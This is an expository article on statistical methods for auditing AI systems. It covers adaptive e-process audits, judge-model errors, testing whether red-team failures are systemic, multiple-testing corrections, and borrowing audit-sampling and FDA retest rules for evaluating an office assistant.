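At each step the auditor, a person or a program, chooses a subgroup of at least the minimum size, draws a case from it at random and scores the system's response. The bets work as they did for the summaries. If the evidence reaches 20, the auditor rejects the model's null and concludes that at least one failure mode exists. The test does not identify the failing subgroup or estimate its failure rate. Suppose the nine summaries came from long threads, foreign-language threads and threads with attachments. The auditor then knows that the system falls short on at least one sizeable kind of thread, but most of the evidence may have come from one kind or all three may have contributed.

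Evidence that stays below 20 does not show that the system is sound, since the auditor may simply have chosen the wrong subgroups. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, the auditor's null, which is about the search strategy:

by case m at the latest, the strategy settles on failing subgroups and selects only those from then on.

The number m is the auditor's budget for finding a failure mode. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the system passes this audit.

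No test of the auditor's null is useful before case m. With a budget of m = 40, a strategy could choose the same sound subgroups for the first 39 cases in two possible worlds, then from case 40 onwards choose only failing subgroups in the first world and only sound ones in the second. The first 39 results have the same distribution in both worlds, so no test can use them to distinguish the two. If a test wrongly passes the system before case 40 at most 5% of the time in the first world, it can correctly pass it that early at most 5% of the time in the second. Zhou and colleagues prove this for every test that controls false alarms at all stopping times.

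The auditor can still test the model's null from the start, but begins betting against the auditor's null only at case m. Suppose the requirement is a 90% success rate and the auditor bets on a success rate of 98%. Each success then multiplies the evidence by 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The evidence takes 36 successes in a row to reach 20, so with a budget of 40 the assistant cannot pass before case 75. Each failure adds about 19 to the number of successes needed. By comparison, finding a failure mode took nine cases in the earlier example.

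Passing is a weak conclusion, because it rejects only the claim that every subgroup chosen from case m onwards was a failing one. The two hypotheses also leave a gap between them:

| Actual situation | Model's null | Auditor's null | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False | Passed |
| One exists and the strategy settles on it | False | True | Failure mode found |
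| One exists and the strategy does not settle on it | False | False | Either |

The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can run both tests with a threshold of 20, stop when either reaches it, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false verdict. But in the last row, a defective system can pass without any statistical error.

That row disappears if the strategy is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent, meaning that it eventually settles on failing subgroups whenever a failure mode exists. In the limit of an infinite budget, exactly one of the two hypotheses is then true, and passing the audit means that the system has no failure mode of the minimum size. One such strategy is to draw cases at random and use them to train a second model that predicts where the system fails, provided its predictions become accurate as data accumulate. Others come from research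 on bandit problems, in which a program must find the best of many options by trying them.

The theorem does not establish how large a budget a given system needs. A strategy that is certain to find the failure mode eventually may still have little chance of finding it within 40 cases. Nobody can prove consistency for a human red team, but the firm can measure how often the team finds planted defects. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger budget when the stakes are high or the failure modes may be small. For a less demanding audit, they suggest the number of attempts a typical user would make.

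### Four ways to bet

The simplest of their four test statistics, LR, is Wald's likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative. The auditor chooses a margin δ in advance and always bets on a success rate of q − δ. The bets on 70% against a requirement of 90% used δ = 0.2.

The second, LR-UI (UI stands for universal inference, the technique it uses), replaces the fixed alternative with an estimate from earlier cases. If the earlier results suggest that a kind of thread succeeds only 40% of the time, the auditor uses 40% as the alternative. A failure then multiplies the evidence by 6 instead of 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.44. In the experiments, a program calculated the estimate by averaging over a range of possible rates, giving more weight to those that best fit the earlier results. The test remains valid because the program only uses estimates below the required rate and fixes each one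 before the next result comes in.

Both statistics work less well if the auditor needs time to find the problem. Forty successes at the start would reduce the evidence under LR to about 0.00004, and it would then have to grow 460,000-fold to reach 20. The other two statistics, SR-LR and SR-LR-UI, spread the initial money over many possible starting points, an idea from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for detecting a change in a stream of data. If the auditor reserves one cent of the initial dollar for each of the first 100 cases, the cent for case 41 has not yet been bet after the 40 successes and has to grow only 2,000-fold to reach 20. The bets from each starting point are fixed in SR-LR and based on estimates in SR-LR-UI.

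An auditor who can't decide between the four statistics can split the money among them, because a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process. Reporting only the highest of the four isn't valid, because it has up to four times the chance of a false alarm. Restarting at $1 after a losing streak and leaving out the earlier cases also breaks the guarantee, since every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

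### An experiment with altered science questions

For their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the 448 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA dataset, of which 187 are about chemistry, 142 about biology and 119 about physics. They did not test a real model. Instead, they simulated right and wrong answers with probabilities that depended on the subject and the level of education. The required accuracy was 85% and the minimum subgroup size 5%. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%, and there were four versions of chemistry:

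| Version | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large degradation | 25–40% |
| Medium degradation | 50–75% |
| Small degradation | 60–77% |
| No failure mode | 92–96% |

They ran each setting 100 times, with a budget of 40 and at most 250 cases. Their adaptive auditor was a program that trained small neural networks on the question text and retrained them after every answer. It chose questions from the 5% with the lowest predicted accuracy if that prediction was below 85%, and otherwise explored. They compared it with three fixed strategies. One sampled evenly across the known groups, another learned where to look from 30 extra questions before the audit and did not update during it, and an "oracle" was given the failure mode from the start.

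The adaptive auditor found failure modes much more often than the first two fixed strategies. Of its four statistics, SR-LR-UI detected failure modes most often. Spreading the betting wealth over several starting points helped when the bets used estimates, but made little difference with fixed bets. The oracle sometimes needed only 15 to 25 cases.

None of the methods produced a false alarm in the version without a failure mode, and all of them passed the system at high rates. The adaptive auditor needed more cases than the fixed strategies to pass it. Zhou and colleagues consider this desirable, because a strategy that is good at finding the questions on which the system does worst makes it harder to show that the system does well enough even on those.

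Audits using the two weak strategies often passed the degraded systems too. An auditor who spreads the cases evenly uses many of them on biology and physics, and the system's successes there count as evidence against the auditor's null. Zhou and colleagues point out that the verdict is mathematically correct, since the system did pass this audit, but that readers may take it as a sign of robustness. A firm could therefore obtain a pass for a system that answers most chemistry questions wrongly by hiring an auditor who doesn't focus on chemistry.

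The experiment is less informative about small failure modes because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, far more than the 5% minimum. With the large degradation, accuracy over all 448 questions could be at most 75%, so a random sample of the whole set would reveal a problem without any search.

### An experiment with clinical notes

The second experiment used real errors from a hospital's language-model pipeline, which reads clinical notes and extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, substance use and safety, in 28 categories. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts in 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set the required agreement at 83%, which 11 categories did not meet. They ran 40 repetitions, each with a budget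 of 40, a maximum of 400 cases and 20 random cases at the start.

SR-LR-UI again detected the problem most often and needed the fewest cases, apart from a strategy that was given the weak categories in advance. The adaptive auditor used the text of the notes and the category definitions, and it learned to sample the weak categories more often. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

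This demonstrates adaptive testing better than the science questions do, because the overall accuracy was above the requirement and would have hidden the problem. The demonstration is still limited, since all the notes came from one medical centre and 11 failing categories are relatively easy to find. Each category made up 3.6% of the comparisons, below the 5% minimum for a failure mode, so the failing subgroup had to include cases from at least two categories. A third experiment, with bird photographs and simulated errors, gave similar results. The auditors in all three experiments were programs, so the results do not show how well the method works with human red-teamers.

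### Chance must pick the case

The guarantee depends on drawing cases at random within the chosen subgroup. If the assistant summarises 95% of long threads correctly, it has a 5% chance of failing on a random one, and betting on failure loses money on average. A red-teamer who writes a long thread to confuse the assistant may have a much higher chance of making it fail. Three such failures in a row would take the evidence to 27, and she would reject the model's null even though it is true. A skilled enough red-teamer could cause the same false rejection for any system that isn't perfect.

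In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues discuss auditors who have to write or generate their cases because no data from real use exist yet. Ideally, such an auditor would know that the chosen subgroup reaches the minimum size and would generate cases in the same proportions as real use. They consider the first condition plausible for an auditor with enough prior knowledge, but the second depends heavily on how well the auditor can generate cases. They recommend describing the result in terms of the process that generated the cases. A failure mode found this way may fall below the minimum size in real use, and a pass applies only to the population as the generator represents it.

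In the science experiment, their own program usually skipped the random draw and picked the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which is a subgroup of one. This did no harm because every question in a category had the same simulated chance of a wrong answer. With real questions, a program that learns to find the hardest ones within a sound subgroup could raise false alarms.

The calculation therefore cannot include the red team's 12 failures in 400 probes, but it can use the team's descriptions of suspicious kinds of request, as the estimate of the failure rate in use does. A program only has to check in the log that requests of that kind are common enough and draw cases from them at random. The red-teamer can base the description on earlier failures, a hunch or inside knowledge of the software.

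If testers know the selection probability of every case, they can also use e-processes to get an interval for the average failure rate. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a fixed pool of test cases. At each step, it combines the scores so far with predicted scores for the remaining cases, then corrects the predictions using the newest result, weighted by the inverse of its selection probability. It runs a separate e-process for each possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the evidence against them has stayed below the threshold. The interval is valid at every step, so testers can stop when the interval is narrow enough. In experiments, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer scored cases than the methods it was compared with.

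The interval applies only to the pool. Extending it to all use adds a margin that depends on the size of the pool. With 20,000 requests and half of the permitted error assigned to this step, the margin is about one percentage point in each direction. That is acceptable for a requirement of 90%, but far too coarse for measuring how often an assistant sends unconfirmed e-mails if it does so in 0.05% of requests.

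### Small subgroups and strict limits

The minimum subgroup size affects which defects the audit can detect. A defect that affects fewer requests than the minimum can still produce a failing subgroup if the auditor adds correctly handled requests to reach the minimum, but these lower the subgroup's failure rate. For the summaries, with a permitted failure rate of 10% and a minimum size of 5%, a defect on its own goes undetected if it spoils fewer than 0.5% of all summaries, which is fewer than 1,000 a month out of 200,000.

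For the confirmation rule, the firm would choose a much stricter limit, say a failure rate of 0.1%, and might bet on a rate of 1%. Each failure would then multiply the evidence by 10 and each success by 0.991, so two failures within the first 179 cases would be enough to reject the model's null. Passing would take far longer. Even if the auditor bets everything on success, so that a single failure rules out passing, the model must succeed 2,995 times in a row from case m onwards, which is the same sample size as in the acceptance plan that allows no failures at the same limit.

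The strict limit still doesn't catch the missing confirmation check in the calendar tool. All ten affected requests a month fail, but the smallest permitted subgroup that contains them has 10,000 requests, so its failure rate is exactly the permitted 0.1%. The test treats those ten e-mails the same whether they contain lunch plans or the terms of a merger. A firm worried about rare but severe harm can lower the minimum subgroup size, which makes the search longer, or test the dangerous functions separately.

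An auditor needs a written standard to bet against, and these numbers have to come from it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that regulations define some standards of fairness precisely enough to audit, while much work on AI safety assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

### The judge must be right, and stay the same

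False flags from a judge model count as failures, so they make the bets more profitable than they should be. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in a random sample by comparing the flag rate with the rate the judge would produce for a system exactly at the permitted limit.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If an assistant fails at the permitted rate of 10%, the judge will flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of its summaries. If the tester still bets against 10%, the expected evidence after 40 cases is about 20. Ville's inequality requires it to be at most 1, so the tester has to bet against 13.5% for the guarantee to hold.

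Feng, Shen and colleagues also tighten their test to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. But overall error rates are not enough for adaptive testing. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good summaries overall but 20% of those in foreign languages, an adaptive auditor will focus on the foreign-language threads and report a failure mode that may not exist. The firm has to use the judge's highest false-flag rate for any kind of thread, or have people check the cases that produced the evidence.

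A judge can also change during a long audit, for instance when its provider updates the model without notice. To detect this, Li reserves a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the current judge score one of them at regular intervals. A second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The items and labels don't change, so a growing gap must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the system look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

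## When does a failure point to a systemic defect?

An adaptive audit can show that an assistant falls short on some sizeable kind of request, but not which kind or why. Red teams usually start instead with a single failure, such as the unconfirmed e-mail to the supplier, and want to know whether it comes from a systemic defect. To conclude that it does, the firm has to establish four claims.

| Claim | Test | What the test can rule out |
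|---|---|---|
| The failure is real | A second judge | A mistaken verdict |
| It recurs | Repeated runs of the same input | A rare chance output |
| It recurs in similar cases | Random variation of the input | A quirk of one input |
| A common cause explains the recurrence | Changing only the suspected cause | A feature that is present by coincidence |

Checking in this order saves work. If the judge is wrong, repeated runs will only repeat its mistake, and if the failure doesn't recur on similar inputs, the firm has no class of failures to find a cause for.

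### A real failure that recurs

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and only as much as their mistakes differ. When failures are rare, a judge that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs may be right about only 5% of the outputs it flags (all rates in this section are invented unless a source is named). If a second judge with the same error rates also flags an output, the probability of a real failure rises to 83% if the two judges err independently, but stays at 5% if they make all the same mistakes.

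Two language models that read the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, so it is better to check the first model's verdicts against a different kind of evidence. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on one family of attacks against AI agents with a record of which attacks the agents had executed over a network. The two success rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points. For the office assistant, the mail server's log can provide this evidence.

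Repeated runs of the same input show whether it tends to cause the failure or the failure was a rare chance event. The supplier request failed in seven of ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 93% for its failure rate. The interval is wide, but it is enough to establish that the failure recurs.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote school mathematics problems as templates with interchangeable names and numbers, created about 100,000 versions of each, and had three small language models answer every version many times. They counted a version as failed only if the most common answer was wrong. As they included more runs in each vote, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs, because voting removes occasional errors.

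### Twenty neighbouring cases

To find out whether the failure recurs in similar cases, the tester draws new cases at random from the neighbourhood of the failing one. Suppose that neighbouring cases fail 1% of the time if the failure is isolated and 30% of the time if it is systemic. If k of 20 neighbours fail, the evidence for "systemic" over "isolated" is

(0.30/0.01)ᵏ × (0.70/0.99)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

Each failure multiplies the evidence by 30, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.71.

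| Failures among 20 neighbours | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 to 1 for "isolated" |
| 1 | 24 to 1 for "isolated" |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 for "systemic" |
| 3 | 75 to 1 for "systemic" |

The original failure does not count among the 20, since it is the reason for drawing them. The neighbours also have to be separate requests. Twenty rewordings of one thread would tend to pass or fail together, so the formula would overstate the evidence.

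The firm still has to combine this evidence with how often its red team's finds are systemic. If one in 50 has been systemic, three failures among 20 neighbours raise the odds of a systemic defect from 1:49 to about 1.5:1, and the firm should draw more neighbours. If one in two has been systemic, the same result is nearly conclusive.

A clean result is also less reassuring than the table suggests if the defect is weaker than expected. If a defect makes 5% of neighbours fail, 20 passes favour "isolated" by only 2.3 to 1, while three failures would still favour "systemic" by about 62 to 1. A small neighbourhood sample can therefore confirm a moderate defect if it happens to include a few failures, but it can rule out only a strong one.

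### Who defines "neighbouring"?

The tester has to choose the neighbourhood before doing the calculation. Three testers who chose different neighbourhoods could each draw 20 neighbours of the supplier e-mail and reach different conclusions about the same assistant.

One tester keeps the thread and changes only the supplier's name. If the name makes no difference, about 14 of the 20 will fail, but she will have learnt only that the name doesn't matter. Another draws logged requests about threads that contain a colleague's approval. The assistant fails on 20% of those, so he should expect four failures. The last tester draws from all logged requests for a thread summary. If 3% of those threads contain a colleague's approval, and nothing else triggers the failure, she has an 89% chance of seeing no failures. From the table, she would then conclude at odds of 1,000 to 1 that the failure is isolated.

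One real example from the mathematics problems is a template about counting a juggler's blue golf balls. On this template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In two other model-template pairs, a single value accounted for 81% of the failures in one and 86% in the other. A tester who started from a failed 2/7 problem and randomised every number would draw mostly problems with other fractions, and could easily conclude that the failure was isolated. If she kept the 2/7 and randomised the rest, she would see repeated failures.

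Failures are not always this concentrated. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly failures were spread in 17 pairings, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The most uneven feature in each pairing scored between 0.21 and 0.98. The researchers left out pairings with too few failures to analyse.

People disagree about neighbourhoods even when they see the same evidence. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at groups of photographs in which a program had mostly failed to detect an object. They described where they thought the program did badly, and the researchers tested the descriptions on new photographs that matched them. Different people often described the same group differently.

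Some of the descriptions were also wrong, because the photographs in a group can share a feature that does not cause failures elsewhere. A program that misses stop signs in a dozen snowy photographs may still detect them in most other snowy photographs, but an algorithm that collects failures is not designed to include those successes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends testing a hypothesis on all the cases that fit the description, whether or not the program failed on them.

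No neighbourhood is uniquely correct, but a tester can keep her choice from determining the result. She can write down the rule that defines the neighbourhood before drawing any cases, draw the cases from real use where possible, and report the rule with the count. She can also test several neighbourhoods of increasing width. In the supplier example, failure rates of 70%, 20% and 0.6% would show how quickly the rate falls as the requests become less similar to the original.

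### Changing only the suspected cause

Four failures among 20 threads with a colleague's approval show that such threads are risky, but not that the approval causes the failures. These threads may also be longer than others, or more likely to involve outside suppliers. To separate these explanations, the tester takes a failing thread and replaces the approval ("fine, send it") with a neutral remark of the same length, leaving everything else unchanged.

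A single run of each version is not enough, because the output varies by chance. If the phrase had no effect and both versions failed 70% of the time, there would still be a 21% chance that the original failed and the altered version passed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares many outputs from before and after a change, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than ordinary variation. For the office assistant, counting failures is enough. If the original fails in 14 of 20 runs and the altered version in one of 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

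The tester should also insert the approval into threads that the assistant handled correctly. Removing it from failing threads shows whether those failures depended on it, and inserting it shows whether it is enough to cause new ones. *TRUE* (2026) applies both changes to errors in mathematics, reasoning and programming tasks, and recalculates the correct answer where the change affects it.

These experiments identify a trigger in the input, but the root cause is a property of the system or its setting, and there may be several candidates. The assistant may treat any text in a thread as the user's own instructions, or the software that checks for confirmation may search the whole conversation for words of approval. The developers have to change the system to find out which explanation is right. If they make the check ignore quoted text and the failures stop across the whole class, they have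 found a root cause. If the failures continue, the phrase is still the trigger, but their explanation for it was wrong.

### Fresh cases for confirmation

The data that suggested a cause cannot also confirm it. A tester looking for a connection between the three seemingly unrelated failures in the 400-probe campaign could check whether all three happened in long threads, in the afternoon, with an attachment, and so on. Suppose she checks 20 features that are unrelated to one another, each present in half of all probes. Even if none of these features contributed to the failures, the chance that all three failures share a given feature is one in eight, and the chance that they share at least one of the 20 is 93%.

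A tester can use the failures she has already found to come up with ideas, as long as she tests those ideas on cases that didn't suggest them. Before drawing these cases, she has to set the description of the suspect class, the number of cases, the scoring rule and the result that would count as confirmation. For example, she might draw 20 new threads from the class and require at least three failures. If the class fails only 1% of the time, this test will wrongly confirm it about once in 1,000 attempts. The test will confirm a class that fails 30% of the time in 96% of attempts, but one that fails 5% of the time in only 8%.

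To confirm what a campaign's log suggests, a red team needs new cases, drawn from real use or written by someone who has not seen the earlier results. Researchers with a fixed set of test cases often split it at random, using one half for discovery and the other for confirmation, but this does not work for a red-team log. If the log contains a forwarded thread and eight variations of it, the split would spread them over both halves, so the second half would seem to confirm whatever the first suggested.

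Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested the split into discovery and confirmation halves on 160 questions that required a language model to look up codes in linked tables. They had deliberately made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. The gap between the two groups was 67 percentage points in the discovery half and 48 in the confirmation half. For another pattern, the gap rose from 27 points to 42. So with 80 questions in each half, either half alone would give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

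Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains of lookups in different combinations with other features, such as an indirectly worded question. A firm that counted confirmed patterns could mistake one defect for five. Repantis and colleagues also point out that confirming a pattern does not establish its cause, and that finding the cause still requires changing one thing at a time.

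### Correcting for many explanations

When a tester tries many explanations on the same data, she can require stronger evidence for each one. Repantis and colleagues had 41 candidate features in a second audit, on the public benchmark LongBench v2. If none of the features were related to the errors and the tests were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one feature would look significant at the 5% level.

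The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of candidates, so here it requires a p-value of 0.12% or less. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, but it misses many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of findings that are false, for example to 10%. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.24%, the second smallest with 0.49% and so on up to 10% for the largest. It then accepts every candidate up to the last one that meets its limit. A third method, alpha-investing, tests the candidates in order and uses part of an error allowance on each. According to *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), it has an advantage when the most suspicious candidates come first.

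All of these corrections require an accurate count of the explanations tried. A tester who looks through a list of failures and dismisses 30 ideas before writing one down has tried 31. Nobody can reconstruct that number afterwards, so it is safer for a human red team to test its explanations on fresh cases. The correction then only has to cover the explanations tested on those cases.

Repantis and colleagues measured how well the two safeguards work together. Their own procedure shuffles the features among the questions to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. On shuffled LongBench results, where every pattern was false by construction, it reported at least one pattern 23.0% of the time before the confirmation step and 8.5% after. Benjamini–Hochberg did so less often, 4.6% of the time before confirmation and 1.4% after.

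Both figures should be read alongside the chance of missing a real pattern, which was high. In simulations with the sample sizes of their audits, a feature that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points passed their procedure less than 10% of the time. In the best case, a feature had to raise the error rate by about 36 points to pass 80% of the time. They confirmed no patterns on LongBench or a second public benchmark, and rightly conclude that moderate differences could still exist there.

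### Grouping failures automatically

An automated red team can produce hundreds of failures, too many for a person to compare by hand. Programs can sort them into groups, but a group does not necessarily match an underlying failure mode. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes between errors, the categories researchers create for them, and the failure modes those categories are meant to approximate. The categories depend on choices such as how finely to divide the errors. When *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) repeated its classification with other configurations, "computation error" split into two categories in one case and two different ones in another, though the study judged the overall results to be similar.

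*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for failures and groups them. A language model writes test questions, some on new topics and some as small variations on earlier questions. Another model describes each error, and the program places failures with similar questions and errors close together. It treats dense regions as groups and leaves the remaining failures ungrouped. Finally, a model describes each group, using typical failures and also failures from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help to show where the failures stop. One group's description says that a model designing a library database stored authors' names in the table of books, although it had created a separate table for authors.

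Five annotators with a background in computer science checked the groups. They saw five failures at a time, four from one group and one from another, and identified the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The groups changed with the settings of the grouping program, however. Huang and colleagues found that two failures grouped together under at least one setting were grouped together under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the tested model. In a comparison of five tested models, 32% to 50% of the failures belonged to no group.

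The annotators' judgements show that the groups make sense to people, but not that the model fails throughout the class described. A group contains only failures, so it has no failure rate to compare with a limit. The photograph study found no significant association between how many pictures in a group fitted a person's description and whether the description was correct. To confirm the database failure mode, somebody would have to write new database tasks that fit the description and count the failures.

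Huang and colleagues also prove that testing enough variations of a failed question will identify the failure mode. The proof assumes that similar questions have some minimum chance of failing, which is what neighbourhood sampling is meant to test. It also treats one further failure as enough to identify a failure mode. If variations fail 1% of the time, testing 20 of them would mistake an isolated failure for a failure mode 18% of the time.

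Saban groups test questions by which models fail them, so questions that only the weaker models get wrong go together, whatever their subject. To validate the groups, he left out each of 18 models in turn, formed the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups the missing model would do badly on. The best method scored 0.88, compared with 0.74 for following the majority of models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is stronger evidence than coherence, because the predictions were tested on results that had not shaped the groups. The questions in a group may still share only a similar difficulty and not a cause of failure. More than half of the results were also missing, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average.

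Saban's other check mixed discovery with confirmation. He formed the groups on the real data, then shuffled each model's results 1,000 times and found that the same groups never fitted the shuffled data as well as the real data. The real data had an advantage because he had formed the groups on it. A fair comparison would form new groups after every shuffle, which Saban decided against because of the computation required.

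### The auditors' presumption

Financial auditors who find an error in a sample must treat it as representative of the population unless further work shows otherwise. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), the New Zealand edition of an international standard, requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they find and to consider its possible effect on other areas of the audit (paragraph 12). Paragraph 13 allows them to treat an error as an anomaly, meaning one that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population, only in "extremely rare circumstances". They must first do additional work to obtain "a high degree of certainty" that the error does not affect the rest of the population. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, uses the same wording.

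Suppose an auditor draws 60 payments at random and finds one that no manager approved. The accounts department explains that the manager was ill that day. Unless further checks show that the problem could not have affected other payments, the error counts as representative, and the auditor estimates that one in 60 of all payments lacked approval.

This presumption suits red-team failures for three reasons. First, a firm that wants to release its assistant will be tempted to call each failure a one-off, and it can always find some unusual circumstance to support that. Under the presumption, the firm has to investigate before it can use that excuse. Second, investigating takes little effort compared with the possible harm. Checking 20 neighbours at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, while the failure mode behind the supplier e-mail would send about 120 unconfirmed e-mails a month. Third, many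 failures that look accidental turn out to be systematic, as the mathematics problems show.

The main objection is that the auditors' rule depends on how they choose their samples. The standard requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection, and that auditors who rely on judgement choose items with typical characteristics. A red-teamer looks for atypical items. If the failures she found counted as representative in the auditors' sense, the firm would have to treat her attack success rate as the failure rate in use.

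A long search will also turn up isolated failures. If 1% of probes fail for no lasting reason, 400 probes will produce about four such failures, and an automated campaign with 10,000 probes will produce about 100. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) observe that many failures of AI systems are random one-off errors. They argue that a single bug report can be enough to find a fault in ordinary software, but that developers need several examples of the same problem in an AI system. There is better reason to suspect a common cause when a red-teamer finds a failure by following a hunch about a weakness than when a program finds one by trying everything.

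Finally, an auditor can examine every payment made while the manager was ill, but nobody can examine every request that users might send. If "a high degree of certainty" meant certainty about every possible request, no firm could show that a failure was isolated.

The firm can still bear the burden of proof despite these objections, which apply to projecting the failure rate and to setting an impossible standard of proof. A reasonable version for red-team findings would treat every verified failure as systemic until the firm has tested the failure's neighbourhood, without estimating how often the failure occurs in use. The firm would decide in advance how much evidence to require, based on the possible harm. For a minor failure, it might require 59 random neighbours without a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on the neighbourhood's failure rate at 5%. For unconfirmed e-mails, it might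 require 299, which lowers the bound to 1%. Somebody other than the developers should approve the definition of the neighbourhood, since a convenient definition would make the test easy to pass.

The firm can adopt the auditors' rule unchanged for failures in a random sample, such as the 628 requests of an acceptance plan. These failures represent the population, so the firm should not drop one from the count merely because it has a plausible explanation for it. Even when auditors have proved that an error is an anomaly and excluded it from the projection, XRB requires them to add its effect to the total if it remains uncorrected.

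## When is it sound to enlarge the sample after a failure?

Suppose the office assistant misspells a client's name in a draft. The firm considers this a minor failure and will treat it as isolated if it can show that fewer than 5% of similar requests go wrong in the same way. It draws 59 similar requests at random and allows no failures, so a neighbourhood with a failure rate of 5% would pass only 4.8% of the time. One of the 59 fails. The product manager says that the tester was unlucky and should draw another 59. (All figures about the assistant in this section are invented.)

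If the firm discards a failed first sample and draws a new one, a neighbourhood with a 5% failure rate gets two chances to pass, and the consumer's risk rises to 9.5%. With five chances, it rises to 22%. The final report would show 59 clean cases, and a reader could not tell whether they came from the first sample or the fifth.

The manager has a point, because if the assistant misspells names in only 0.5% of such requests, it is well within the limit but still fails the 59-case plan 26% of the time. Expansion sampling, which means inspecting more cases because of a failure, can correct for such bad luck. It is sound only if the rule for expanding accounts for the failure that prompted it.

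### Testing into compliance

Drug makers are also tempted to keep testing after a failure. In its 2022 guidance on results outside the permitted range, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes firms that repeat a laboratory test until it passes and then disregard the earlier failure. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific and objectionable under its manufacturing rules. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) connects the objection with the US government's 1993 court case against the drug maker Barr Laboratories.

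FDA allows retests. A firm should set the maximum number in writing beforehand and should not change it in response to the results. If the laboratory finds clear evidence of its own error, such as a spilled solution, the retest replaces the original result, though the firm has to keep both on record. If it finds no error, the failing result stands, and whoever decides on the batch has to consider it along with the passing ones. The firm also cannot use an average to dismiss the failure. With a lower limit of 90%, an original result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% have a passing average, but FDA points out that the retests tend to confirm the failure.

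Passing retests can still outweigh a failure. In one of FDA's examples, a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount of its ingredient. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests of the same sample give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm finds no laboratory error, but also nothing unusual in production, and all other tests of the batch agree with the retests. After such an investigation, FDA accepts that the firm might conclude the first result was wrong and release the batch.

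Seven clean reruns of a failed request to an AI assistant are much weaker evidence that the original result was a mistake than seven passing laboratory retests would be. The laboratory tests portions of one well-mixed sample, so the true value is the same each time and an outlying result suggests a faulty measurement. The assistant produces a new output on every run, so the original failure can be real even if no rerun repeats it. The closest equivalent of a laboratory retest is to check the same output again, using another judge or the mail server's log. The failure counts unless that check shows that the first judge was mistaken.

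### A second sample that belongs to the plan

A double sampling plan gives the assistant a second chance without raising the consumer's risk, because the firm includes the possible second draw in its calculation from the start. For a limit of 5%, the firm can draw 72 cases. It passes the neighbourhood if none fail and rejects it if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, the firm draws 26 more and passes the neighbourhood only if none of those fail.

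At a failure rate of 5%, the probability of passing is

0.95⁷² + (72 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷¹) × 0.95²⁶ = 2.49% + 2.49% = 4.98%.

The first term is the probability that all 72 cases are clean. The expression in brackets is the probability of exactly one failure among the 72, and the last factor is the probability that the 26 further cases are clean. With 25 further cases instead of 26, the total would be 5.1%.

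The table compares this plan with the original one, with one forgotten retry, and with a single sample of 93 that allows one failure.

| Procedure | Chance of passing at a 5% failure rate | At 1% | At 0.5% | Average number of cases at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 cases, no failures | 4.8% | 55% | 74% | 59 |
| The same, with one fresh retry | 9.5% | 80% | 93% | 74 |
| 72 cases, then 26 if one fails | 5.0% | 76% | 92% | 79 |
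| 93 cases, one failure allowed | 5.0% | 76% | 92% | 93 |

The double plan passes good neighbourhoods almost as often as the retry does, with about half the consumer's risk and only five more cases on average. It gives nearly the same protection as the single sample of 93, with fewer cases.

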